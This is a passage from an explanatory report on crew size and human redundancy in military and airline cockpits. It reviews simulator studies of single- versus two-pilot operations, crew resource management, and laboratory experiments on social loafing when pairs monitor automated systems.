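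Respondents mostly favoured the arrangement they knew. Crews of the other three aircraft rated two seats above one, while Hornet pilots usually rated one seat higher. Only 53 of the replies came from Hornet pilots, so the overall majority for two seats mainly reflects who answered. The table gives the answers about future aircraft. The percentages are the shares of all pilots and of all flight officers who rated one and two seats equally likely to succeed.

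| Mission | Hornet pilots' preference | Pilots who saw no difference | Flight officers who saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority (fighting other aircraft) | One seat | 33% | 22% |
| Close air support (attacks near friendly troops) | One seat | 33% | 19% |
| Attacks behind the front, low or medium threat | One seat | 35% | 24% |
| Attacks behind the front, high threat | One seat, slightly | 28% | 9% |
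| Attacks behind the front, night or bad weather | None | 29% | 9% |
| Suppressing enemy air defences | One seat | 44% | 23% |

Flight officers were judging whether their own jobs should exist, and loyalty to one's own aircraft could explain much of the rest. Such loyalty explains the differences between missions less well. Hornet pilots preferred one seat, but not for night or bad-weather attack. Tomcat crews, whose main job was air combat, thought a second person added less to success in air combat than in night or high-threat attack.

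Pilots also expected technology to lighten their work, while flight officers expected little change. One A-6 pilot who had been a flight officer wrote that the more information a lone person faces, the more "spills out the bucket". Britt and Cain concluded that night and high-threat attack still seemed to call for two people, and that the Navy should buy at least some two-seat aircraft. But their evidence is opinion, and most Hornet pilots had never flown operationally with a second crew member.

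### Counting overloads in a helicopter that did not exist

The US Army wanted a single pilot for the LHX, a light scout and attack helicopter it was planning in the 1980s. *A Comparative Analysis of Tilt Rotor Aircraft Versus Helicopters Using Simulator Results* (Mislick, 1988) lists the expected benefits: a smaller, more agile aircraft, fewer aircrew and lower costs. But the pilot would have to fly below treetop height, at night and under fire, while finding targets, choosing weapons and reporting to other units.

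Since there was no LHX to test, researchers predicted the workload from a list of tasks. They broke 24 missions into segments and chose 29 segments to analyze, such as searching for enemy aircraft or handing a target over to another helicopter. They then split each segment into small tasks and estimated how long each would take.

Aldrich and Szabo explain the method in *Predicting Operator Workload During System Design*. Analysts rated each task from 1 to 7 for its demands on sight, hearing, thought and physical control. For every half-second of the mission, a computer added up the ratings of all the tasks one person was doing, separately for each kind of demand. A total of 8 or more counted as an overload. If watching the ground rates 5 for sight and reading a display rates 4, a pilot who does both at once scores 9 and is overloaded. When a second person reads the display, neither person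 is overloaded.

The segment counts below come from Hickman and colleagues and the number of separate overloads from Mislick.

| | One crew member | Two crew members |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with an overload, without automation | 29 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Separate overloads, without automation | 263 | 43 |
| Segments with an overload, with full automation | 2 of 29 | 0 of 29 |

Adding a second crew member removed 84% of the overloads. Most of the lone pilot's overloads came from physical control, such as moving levers and switches, and these fell by 93%. Visual and mental overloads fell by about 70%. The copilot, who handled nearly every task except flying, had 40 of the 43 overloads that remained.

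The same table contains the best evidence for the single seat. Adding a person reduced the number of overloaded segments from 29 to 15, while full automation left a lone pilot with only 2, reconnaissance and attacking ground targets. But the Army did not yet have full automation, which would have included equipment that found and recognised targets by itself and steered the helicopter around the terrain. An early draft of the Army's requirements left out some of this equipment, and Hickman and colleagues warned that overloads might increase as a result. They advised the Army to use two seats until the equipment had matured and simulator trials had shown that one pilot could cope.

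They also described an early simulation in which four pilots each flew a helicopter alone. While a pilot was guiding a missile to a tank, other enemy weapons often shot the helicopter down. The Phantom's pilot had a similar problem with the Sparrow. Better equipment could do some of the second person's work here too, since a missile that guides itself leaves the pilot free to look around.

When the Army used the workload predictions, nobody had checked them against real crews. Aldrich and Szabo state that the predictions "have not been validated". They planned to have other specialists rate the tasks again and then test pilots in a simulator to see whether performance dropped where the model predicted an overload. Meanwhile, the team was applying the method to three more Army helicopters.

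The lack of validation weakens the absolute numbers more than the comparison between crews. The threshold of 8 is a convention, and two tasks rated 4 may not strain a person as much as one rated 7 and one rated 1, but the same threshold applied to both crew sizes. The method also counts overloads but not delays, which is a more serious gap for the argument over seats. A copilot whose ratings never reach 8 may still keep the pilot waiting for an answer. The LHX became the two-seat RAH-66 Comanche, which the Army cancelled in 2004.

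### Two seats again, for some missions

Hickman and colleagues recount that the number of seats had switched between one and two before. Early jets that bombed by day had one, while the A-6 and F-111, which could attack in any weather, had two. Better computers then let the F-15, F-16 and Hornet return to one. In 1985, however, none of these three could make low-level attacks at night and in bad weather. Planners had decided that the new versions for these attacks would carry two people, for reasons including workload, training and survival.

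The F-15E followed that plan. The original F-15 was a single-seat fighter, and the new version put a weapon systems officer behind the pilot to work the sensors and guide bombs during long night attacks. The Air Force did not follow the plan consistently with the F-16, and also sent single-seat F-16s on night attacks. Britt and Cain thought the 1991 Gulf War had shown that lone pilots in F-16s and Hornets could do such work, but with difficulty.

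The Navy bought its next fighter, the Super Hornet, in a single-seat version, the F/A-18E, and a two-seat version, the F/A-18F. The two-seater mostly replaced the Tomcat. While the pilot flies, the F/A-18F's second crew member can operate the sensors and weapons during a strike, or direct other aircraft attacking close to friendly troops.

Automation also shrank larger crews. McDonnell Douglas, which made the Hornet, had 26 crews do the work of the EA-6B's four-person crew in a simulator of a two-person Hornet. In Aviation Week's *Two Will Do*, a company representative calls the results "very favorable", though the company was trying to sell the aircraft. The Navy later replaced the EA-6B with the EA-18G, a version of the F/A-18F with a crew of two.

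## Airline cockpits with two pilots and with one

Airliner crews shrank too. In the early 1950s, a long-haul airliner might carry a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that safety did not justify requiring a third crew member on new jets. By the late 1980s, manufacturers were designing even their largest aircraft for two pilots.

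Large airliners still carry at least two pilots. As in a two-seat fighter, the second shares the work and catches errors. The second pilot also takes over if the first falls ill or asleep, which seldom happens, but hundreds of lives may depend on it when it does. Automation that lightens the work may not catch errors or replace a sick pilot.

### A crew that knew it was short of fuel

On 28 December 1978 the crew of United Airlines flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people aboard, had landing gear trouble while approaching Portland, Oregon. The captain circled near the airport for about an hour while the crew investigated and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. When the captain planned on another 15 minutes in the air, the flight engineer replied that this would leave them very low on fuel. About 25 minutes later the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.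 The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain for not responding to the warnings. It also faulted the other two crew members for either not grasping the urgency or not communicating it.

A shortage of people did not cause this accident. The crew had divided the work so that the engineer had the fuel gauges in view and time to read them, but the captain did not change the plan in response to what the engineer knew.

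In January 1979 NASA published a simulator study by H. P. Ruffell Smith which suggested that other crews had similar problems. Eighteen three-person airline crews flew a Boeing 747 simulator from Washington to New York and then set off for London. On the second leg, they had to shut down an engine because of low oil pressure. They then had to decide where to land and how much fuel to dump, while coping with a hydraulic failure, bad weather and a flight attendant who asked for help at awkward moments. Crews made more errors on this leg than on the first, but the number varied widely. Ruffell Smith linked the differences in their decisions to how well captains used the other people in the cockpit.

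NASA held a workshop on the subject for airlines later that year, and United began a training course in 1981. Such courses, which became known as crew resource management, teach crews to share tasks, speak up and cross-check each other.

Today one pilot is the "pilot flying", who controls the aircraft's path, usually through the autopilot. The other is the "pilot monitoring", who handles the radio and checklists and watches the pilot flying. Airlines used to call the second role "pilot not flying", and the new name makes clear that watching is part of the job. Captains and first officers normally swap roles from one flight to the next.

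Some of the techniques are older than the training. Call-outs are set phrases that pilots speak at set moments, such as when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. In challenge and response, one pilot reads out a checklist item and the other checks the switch or instrument and answers. The training added practice in questioning a captain. First officers learn to state a concern plainly and repeat it if the captain does not react.

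Set phrases let pilots coordinate with less time and effort, because a call-out takes only a second or two and neither pilot has to work out what the other means. They also help a pilot notice when the other is ill. Many airlines teach pilots to take control if a colleague twice fails to answer.

Learning all this takes time. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, a study of single-pilot airliners, describe a 2014 proposal by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to require 24 hours of initial training for pilots who fly in crews and at least 8 for those who fly complex aircraft alone.

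### Evidence for the training

There is good evidence that the training changes what crews do, but little that it prevents accidents. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations in 2001. Pilots generally liked the courses and learned from them, and many behaved differently afterwards, but the reviewers could not establish whether flying had become safer. In 2008 Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Accidents are too rare for a useful comparison of trained and untrained crews. The training's effect on safety is also hard to isolate because airlines introduced it in the same decades as better warning systems and more reliable engines.

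Supporters often cite United flight 232, a DC-10 that lost all its hydraulic systems over Iowa in 1989. The crew and an off-duty instructor steered it with engine thrust alone, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived the crash landing. The captain, Al Haynes, credited the training, though nobody knows how an untrained crew would have done.

The safety board's 1994 review covered 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 that involved errors by US airline crews. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to notice or challenge a colleague's error. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the 37 accidents, so the job of objecting usually fell to the junior pilot. The review could not count flights on which someone did speak up, so it does not show how often monitoring fails. Still, a second person does not always catch errors. In laboratory experiments, pairs of students missed an automated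 aid's faults about as often as students working alone.

NASA's Clayton Foushee and colleagues found in 1986 that crews who had just flown together for several days, despite being more tired, performed better in a simulator than rested crews who had not.

### Taking a pilot out of a 737

NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration compared flying the same aircraft with two pilots and with one. Thirty-six pilots from five airlines, paired into 18 crews, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque over two days. In the two-pilot flights, both pilots were present throughout. In the reduced-crew flights, something failed while the captain was resting, unable to see or hear the cockpit, and the captain returned two minutes after the warning. In the single-pilot flights, one pilot flew alone.

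The pilots faced six failures. Two gave no warning at first. The other four set off warnings, and two of those also left no autopilot available. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues describe the two with warnings and an available autopilot, a hydraulic leak in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* and an electrical failure in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*. For each failure, they compared six flights in each arrangement.

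The leak disabled one of the aircraft's hydraulic systems about five minutes before the descent and disconnected one of the two autopilots. In the electrical failure, one generator's drive shaft broke and the other generator could not carry the whole load. The aircraft began switching off equipment to save power, and many warning lights came on. The pilots needed the checklist for disconnecting the broken drive, because leaving it connected could damage the generator further and even start an engine fire.

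| | Two pilots | Captain returns after two minutes | One pilot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak: mean time to start the right checklist | 0.9 min | 3.4 min | 2.9 min |
| Leak: flights with a missed checklist item | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Leak: workload of the pilot flying (0–100) | 35 | 29 | 53 |
| Electrical: mean time to start any checklist | 1.7 min | 4.0 min | 1.7 min |
| Electrical: flights that used the right checklist | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
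| Electrical: workload of the pilot flying (0–100) | 47 | 42 | 67 |

In the hydraulic leak, two pilots started the right checklist in about a third of the time one pilot took, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A lone pilot initially had to fly by hand while looking for the page. After starting the checklist, lone pilots took an average of 4.1 minutes to complete it and pairs took 2.5, but times varied too much for this difference to be statistically significant.

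In the electrical failure, pairs took on average about 1.5 seconds longer than lone pilots to start a checklist. One slow crew accounts for this, since the other five averaged 77 seconds, compared with 100 for the lone pilots. The lone pilots' average also excludes one who was too busy to run any checklist. Four of the six pairs found the right checklist, compared with two lone pilots, but with so few flights, this difference could easily be due to chance.

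The clearest delay occurred when a colleague was temporarily away. In the electrical failure, nearly all the first officers waited for the captain before starting a checklist, so they began more than two minutes later than pilots who had nobody to wait for. After subtracting the captain's two-minute absence, Kramer and colleagues still found a delay of about 20 seconds, the time it took to brief the captain. In one of the flights with a hydraulic problem, the first officer did not tell the captain how much of the checklist was done. The captain started too far down and missed two items, including switching off the hydraulic pumps. Leaving them on could have caused an electric pump to burn out or catch fire.

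Two pilots flying alone lost track of what the aircraft was doing during the leak. One wanted to hold altitude while investigating the problem but chose the wrong autopilot mode and lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. The other spent nearly ten minutes on checklists while the aircraft descended 12,000 feet. Air traffic control had cleared the descent, but the pilot was not expecting it. In both cases, a second pilot watching the instruments might well have pointed out the descent.

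In both failures, lone pilots rated their workload about 20 points higher than pilots with a colleague. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a comparison between groups of six can easily miss a real effect, and the difference was in the same direction both times. Workload also rose for the pilot monitoring, who averaged 30 on normal flights and 51 in the electrical failure, while the pilot flying went from 36 to 52.

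The pilots also rated safety from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). Pilots flying alone gave average ratings of 4.3 and 4.5 in the two failures, compared with 1.3 and 1.75 for pilots in two-pilot crews. Like the Navy's flight officers, the pilots were judging an arrangement that might eliminate some of their jobs, so their ratings are more open to bias than the times and missed checklist items.

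Every flight landed safely. Kramer and colleagues concluded that flying with fewer than two pilots would require a significant redesign of the automation. Their test shows what happens when a pilot leaves a cockpit built for two, but not how a lone pilot would manage in a cockpit built for one, like the Hornet's, or after training to fly alone. The failures also happened close to the destination, with the route already in the computer, and a lone pilot might have found them harder to handle earlier in a long flight.

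### One pilot awake during cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have asked European regulators about a smaller change, called "extended minimum-crew operations". Airlines now carry extra pilots on the longest flights so that the crew can take turns sleeping. Under the proposal, two pilots would take turns without extra crew, leaving one alone at the controls for up to two and a half hours of cruise. European guidance already lets one of two pilots take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes, so the proposal would mainly make the time alone longer and more routine.

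EASA commissioned a research project from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to find out whether this would be as safe as having two pilots awake. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports on nine crews who flew an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. During the simulated rest break, the captain stayed awake outside the simulator while the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew. The captain returned two or three minutes after being called but was not allowed to help until 15 minutes after the call, a delay meant to represent sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking.

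In one scenario, a passenger fell ill off Portugal, seemed to recover and then became critically ill, while bad weather closed Lisbon airport. In the other, one hydraulic system failed over the Atlantic and a second failed as the captain sat down again. The pilots rated mental demand from 0 to 10 and answered ten questions about situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was going on. The figures are medians, and higher awareness scores are better.

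| | Pilot flying, captain not yet on duty | Pilot flying, captain back on duty | Captain, back on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill passenger: mental demand | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Hydraulic failures: mental demand | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Ill passenger: awareness | 39.0 | 44.7 | 48.3 |
| Hydraulic failures: awareness | 32.8 | 37.4 | 38.6 |

In the medical scenario, the median rating of mental demand rose when the captain came back on duty, even though six of the nine pilots flying rated their own mental demand lower. The two biggest increases came from pilots who had called the captain early, so more of the work of diverting came after the captain returned.

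The hydraulic failures were harder. Two pilots gave the maximum rating for mental demand for the period before the captain was back on duty, though two others gave zero. The study had no flights with both pilots on duty throughout, so it cannot show how much of the demand came from being alone. More than half of the captains started helping before their 15 minutes were up, so the ratings for flying alone partly reflect flying with help. Pilots may not follow such a rule in a real emergency either.

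Even while they were still waiting to help, captains rated their awareness above that of the pilots flying, at 49.6 against 39.0 in the medical scenario. They may have caught up quickly, since many said the A350's displays made this easy. But they were rating their own understanding, and people who have missed something may not know it.

Diversion decisions are a better test of whether the captain's return caught errors. In eight of the 18 flights, the pilot flying chose an airport before the captain could officially take part, and in four of those eight the crew later changed the airport. One pilot had headed for Lisbon after missing a notice that it had closed, and saw the mistake only when the two pilots reviewed the decision together. In a different crew, the captain missed the same notice and also chose Lisbon at first.

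Two pilots did not always reach a better decision. After the hydraulic failures, three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, although it still worked. London therefore appeared to be the only airport with a long enough runway, but it was about an hour farther away, and the aircraft's warning was to land as soon as possible. Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether these crews had forgotten reverse thrust or wanted an extra margin.

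Pilots also had to decide whether the problem justified waking a colleague. In the medical scenario, five of the nine waited to do so until a doctor on board called for an immediate landing. Several mentioned the pressure not to wake a captain without good reason. In the 737 test the captain came back automatically, so that experiment did not measure this source of delay.

In a second European experiment, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues let the resting pilot actually sleep (*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”*, 2025). They planned for ten crews but could recruit only five. The pilots arrived at an Airbus A320 simulator at three in the morning, and this time the captain flew while the first officer slept. Two crews completed the planned rest. For the other three, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, and three minutes later an engine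 caught fire.

Crews with a newly woken first officer took an average of 1.0 minute to press the engine's fire button, compared with 0.9 minutes for crews whose first officer had been awake for about an hour. But one of the three woken first officers felt unfit to act, so the captain had to do both jobs and check his own work. Five crews are too few to show that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, is harmless. A review for the same project found that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes.

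The main problem for the two captains who flew through the full rest period was too little work. Ninety minutes in, both rated their workload at 1 out of 5, the minimum. Their boredom averaged 6 out of 7 and their sleepiness 8.5 out of 9. During the engine fire, captains and first officers rated their workload at around 4. The early start and a ban on coffee probably made the captains sleepier than they would be on many real flights.

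### Taking over from a colleague

US accident records from 1980 to 1989 contain 51 cases of a pilot becoming incapacitated on a scheduled airline flight. Each time, the other pilot landed safely. On charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on aircraft with a single pilot. Rutten and colleagues cite these figures as proof of the danger of flying alone. The figures exaggerate the contrast, because a lone pilot who feels faint and recovers may never report it, while a crash always enters the records. Still, a lone pilot who loses consciousness needs an aircraft that can land itself, as some small aircraft already can.

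Someone or something must also notice if the pilot becomes unwell. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), which presents the European project's main conclusions, cites a 1971 experiment in which one pilot pretended to become subtly incapacitated. The other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice, and in some cases four minutes. A monitoring device would have to match that during cruise and react almost at once near the ground.

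Cameras can track how often a pilot's eyes close, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere. A system that looks for odd control inputs has little data in cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no inputs for long periods. A second pilot can ask a question if the other looks pale or does something strange. In a survey for the project, pilots reported noticing mild incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, so the figure probably includes many cases of ordinary tiredness.

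Two pilots can also fail together. In January 2024 the captain of a Batik Air A320 over Indonesia was taking an agreed nap when the first officer also fell asleep, and neither pilot was awake for 28 minutes. A loss of cabin pressure also affects both pilots. At 35,000 feet a person without oxygen can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time.

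The second pilot must also be able to reach the controls. In 2015 a Germanwings first officer who was alone in the cockpit locked the captain out and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people aboard. Longer periods with one pilot at the controls would give more opportunities for such an act.

### A second pilot on the ground

A lone pilot might get help from an operator on the ground. NASA tested whether an operator who had not been following the flight could catch up fast enough. *Pilot Situation Awareness and Its Implications for Single Pilot Operations* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2015), a study with 35 commercial pilots, compared operators who had some information about the aircraft before a call for help with operators who had none. Operators with little prior knowledge could help immediately, as long as their displays showed the aircraft's systems and surroundings.

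This seems to conflict with the 737 test, in which briefing a returning captain took about 20 seconds and one captain joined a checklist in the wrong place. The displays may explain much of the difference. The 737's panels showed the returning captain what had failed, but not what the first officer had already done about it. A good display could show both, in an aircraft or on the ground.

An operator who served only one flight would save no staff and would be harder to talk to than a colleague in the next seat. The savings come from sharing an operator between flights, and then several might need help at once. Suppose one operator covers ten flights, and each needs half an hour of help once in every 100 hours, at random. The operator is busy

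10 × 0.5 / 100 = 5%

of the time, so about one call in 20 has to wait. These inputs are only an example, and a storm or an airport closure could bring several calls at once.

Brandt and colleagues studied how quickly operators can catch up. To take over from an unconscious pilot, an operator also needs a way to learn that the pilot is unconscious and a radio link that neither faults nor attackers can break. Rutten and colleagues add that boredom might impair such an operator.

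### Why the European project said no

In June 2025 the final report of the European project concluded that resting one pilot in cruise "can currently not be demonstrated" to be as safe as keeping two on duty. No available device detected a sick or drowsy pilot as well as a colleague does. No system could replace the second pilot's checks on all tasks and decisions, and nobody knew how much a newly woken pilot could safely do. The report also noted that healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet visits, while the planned rest period was two and a half hours. A pilot who could not wait would have to hand over to someone who had just woken up.

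The tests did not prove, however, that flying with one pilot at the controls is more dangerous. The simulator experiments were too small to measure accident risk, and the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot. The final report puts the burden of proof on those who want the change, which is reasonable when flying with two pilots is already very safe.

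Manufacturers argue that advanced automation, along with new procedures and training, can make up for the missing pilot. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus listed aims such as managing drowsiness, simplifying the cockpit and reducing the risk of error. Airbus would gain from an aircraft that needs fewer pilots on long flights. But Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to save nothing if the limits on pilots' working hours stay the same, so the financial case depends on regulators relaxing those limits too.

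Pilots' unions oppose the change, which threatens their members' jobs. The US Air Line Pilots Association calls a well-trained pilot the "critical center point" of aircraft safety. Kramer and colleagues point out that hardly any data existed to test that claim, which is why they ran their experiment. The union also hosts a paper by Simons and Maher (2025), which raises medical objections similar to the European project's and adds that data from long flights with extra pilots cannot predict how alert a pilot would be after hours alone. Simons also worked on the European project as a subcontractor, so the paper is not fully independent support.

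EASA accepted the project's conclusion and changed its plans. Its 2025 safety plan focuses on introducing new cockpit technology, including systems that monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload, in aircraft that still have two pilots on duty. The agency will consider smaller crews only if experience on those flights shows that the technology makes flying safer.

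## Laboratory tests of pairs monitoring one automated system

A second airline pilot does more than check the first, so simulated flights cannot isolate the effect of the checking. Since the late 1990s, psychologists have tried to measure it separately by having either one person or two monitor the same automated system, then counting the faults they miss or the checks nobody makes. In most of these experiments, adding a second person helped much less than it should if the two worked independently, and sometimes it had no detectable benefit.

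### Errors that come with the aid

In *Automation*, Skitka reports experiments for NASA in which students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target. They also pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and other buttons when a gauge moved into the red. An automated aid announced most of these events and told the student which button to press. The instructions warned that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, whereas the map and gauges were always right.

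The first experiment compared students who had the aid with students who did not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen. But on the other 88 events they responded correctly 83 times, compared with 72 for students without the aid. Their total score was also higher, so removing the aid would have done more harm than good if every event mattered equally.

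Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. A person with a reliable aid can depend on it even when working without a colleague.

### One student or two

Skitka's second experiment tested whether a human partner would catch these errors. People often do familiar tasks better when others are present, but they may also put in less effort. In one earlier experiment, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

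This time, 144 students worked as 48 pairs and 48 solo operators. In each pair, the "pilot" used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" shared responsibility for watching the screen and also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for navigation and radio work. Each crew again had six chances to make an omission error, by missing an event the aid had not announced, and six to make a commission error, by following a wrong instruction from the aid.

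Crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. Having a second person made no significant difference to either.

Skitka gives no separate averages for pairs and solo operators, but a rough calculation shows how large a difference the experiment could have detected. If partners noticed events independently, a pair's miss rate would be the square of one person's. Solo operators would then have missed about 2.6 of the six unannounced events and pairs about 1.1, for an overall average of 1.85. With 48 crews of each kind, that gap of 1.5 errors would almost certainly have been statistically significant, but a gap of half an error could easily have gone undetected. The experiment therefore rules out the full benefit of independent checking, but not a small one.

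Training did reduce commission errors. A third of the crews were told they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and another third were told they had to. The last third also learned about the two kinds of error people make with such aids and how to avoid them.

| Training | Mean commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check it | 3.31 |
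| Told about omission and commission errors, and that they must check | 2.59 |

Only the last group did significantly better than the others. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, but this had no measurable effect. A few minutes of explanation therefore reduced commission errors more than a second person did, although crews who had heard it still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. None of the training reduced omission errors. One likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas they can catch an unannounced event only if they keep looking at the gauges and map unprompted.

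The set-up probably made the second person less useful than a full-time checker would be. A co-pilot who spotted a problem had to tell the pilot, who had to press the button before the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. The multiplication problems also drew the co-pilot's eyes away from the screen. The students had learned the task only minutes earlier and had not practiced speaking up, as airline crews do in crew resource management training. A companion experiment at NASA found that real pilots working in pairs also made these errors. It did not test pilots working alone, so it could not show whether having a partner reduced the number of errors.

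### Checking less when someone else is checking

Skitka counted errors but did not measure how closely each person monitored the system. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) recorded every check. Its 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated control room in a chemical plant. An automated system reported the state of one reaction chamber after another, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. To check a report fully, participants had to click on two readings and compare them with the report. A chamber disappeared after five seconds if the participant had not started checking. Meanwhile, participants had to order chemicals, which meant doing sums, and open and close valves to change the coolant.

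Some participants had sole responsibility for monitoring the automation. Others heard that a partner at the next desk was monitoring it too, and that only their joint result would count. A partition separated the desks and nobody was allowed to talk, so the pairs spent no effort coordinating. Everyone did the other two tasks alone.

| | Chambers fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person with sole responsibility | 112.28 |
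| One person who shared responsibility | 84.56 |
| Both partners combined | 125.00 |

People who shared the task made 25% fewer checks than people who did it alone, a statistically significant difference. Pairs together still covered 11% more chambers than one person, counting a chamber as covered if at least one partner checked it. However, a gap that large would turn up about 18% of the time if a partner made no real difference. Since 36 people can have formed only about nine pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

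The pairs' lead also shrank after about the first eight minutes. People working alone checked more as they gained practice, while people with partners checked slightly less, and the lead almost vanished for most of the remaining 40 minutes. The experiment lasted only 48 minutes, much less than a working shift, so it cannot show whether the decline would continue.

### What two independent people would cover

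These figures make it possible to compare the pairs with two people who check independently. If each person checks a share p of N chambers, the pair misses only those that both skip, so it covers

N × [1 − (1 − p)²]

People working alone checked 112.28 of 144 chambers, so the probability p that one person checked a given chamber was 0.78. Two people checking independently at that rate would cover 144 × (1 − 0.22²), or about 137 chambers. People with partners checked at a lower rate, p = 0.587, at which a pair would cover about 120. Without loafing, a partner would have added about 25 chambers to what one person covered, but the real pairs added 13.

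Independence means that if one partner skips a chamber, the other is no more likely than usual to skip it. That fails if both skip the same ones, for instance because both are busy or because the reading looks normal. The pair would have covered only 85 chambers if both had checked exactly the same ones, and could have covered all 144 if each had filled the other's gaps, because together they made about 169 checks.

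The averages alone allow any result from 85 to 144. For example, a partner who checks every chamber and one who checks 25 also average about 84.5 each, but together they miss nothing. The formula gives the expected result only if partners are paired at random and all chambers are equally easy to skip. The observed 125 is slightly above the formula's 120, but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. There is no sign that partners tended to skip the same chambers, so reduced effort seems to explain the shortfall.

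The pairs also duplicated much of their work. They made one and a half times as many checks as a person working alone, but about 44 of the 144 chambers received two full checks while 19 received none. If the partners had split the chambers, each would have had 72 to check instead of the 85 they did check, and together they could have covered every chamber, but neither would have caught the other's misreadings.

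Cymek and colleagues designed the automation never to fail during the experiment, so that participants would come to trust it as people trust reliable systems at work. The experiment therefore measured how often people checked the automation, but it provides no direct evidence of how many faults they would have caught.

### When more people make a team less reliable

Loafing might even leave a system less safe than it would be with fewer people. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made this argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led experts to call for more guards at American nuclear sites. He described three ways more guards could reduce security. A single cause might defeat several safeguards at once, as when a guard helps the attackers. Guards might leave the work to each other. And managers who felt well protected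 might take bigger risks.

Cymek and colleagues describe Sagan's numerical example of the second problem, in which loafing lowers individual reliability by about 15% with each added person. The table shows one way this could work out, assuming that a lone guard detects 90% of intruders, that each added guard lowers everyone's detection rate by 13.5 percentage points (15% of the original 90%), and that guards miss intruders independently.

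| Guards | Each guard detects | Team detects | Team would detect without loafing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90.0% | 90% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 94.5% | 99% |
| 3 | 63% | 94.9% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 49.5% | 93.5% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 36% | 89.3% | 99.999% |

Two guards do better than one despite the loafing, so the example favours two operators over one. A third guard adds very little, and five do worse than one, but the later rows assume that loafing keeps growing at the same rate, which the Berlin experiment did not test.

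Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, works out in general when extra people help. Each of n people has a probability p of missing a fault and can lower it by making more effort, at a cost c(p). If everyone misses the fault, all of them pay the same penalty B. With a probability p₀ that there is a fault at all, each person settles at the point where

p₀ pⁿ⁻¹ B = −c′(p)

The left side is what the person would save in expected penalties by lowering p slightly, and the right side is the extra effort this would take. With more colleagues the saving shrinks, because one of them will probably catch the fault anyway. Everyone therefore makes less effort. Multiplying both sides by p/B gives the chance that a fault gets past the whole team:

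p₀ pⁿ = −p c′(p) / B

If halving one's miss rate always takes the same extra effort, whether from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%, then c(p) = −k ln p for some constant k. The right side then equals k/B, and the number of people makes no difference. For example, if one person alone would miss 10% of faults, each of two people would let their own miss rate rise to about 32%, and together they would again miss 10%. Cheng shows more generally that extra people help only if each further halving takes more effort than the one before. That seems plausible for watching a screen, where a person can catch the obvious faults at a glance but needs constant attention to catch the last few.

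In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn added to Sagan's warning a concern that extra guards could weaken a force's sense of being a valued team. But Bunn saw such arguments only as a reason for managers to think carefully about numbers, since more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that a mechanism is consistent, but its estimate of how strong the mechanism is among real guards depends on the numbers put in.

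### Telling people that their own work counts

In Cheng's model, people loaf because they share one penalty, so they should have less reason to loaf if each expects to be judged separately. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) tested this with 46 people in a similar simulated chemical plant. One group worked alone, another had partners, and a third had partners but knew that the experimenters would track each person's monitoring and give feedback on it. People with partners and no feedback checked the automation significantly less than those working alone or expecting feedback, and were more likely to miss its unexpected failures.

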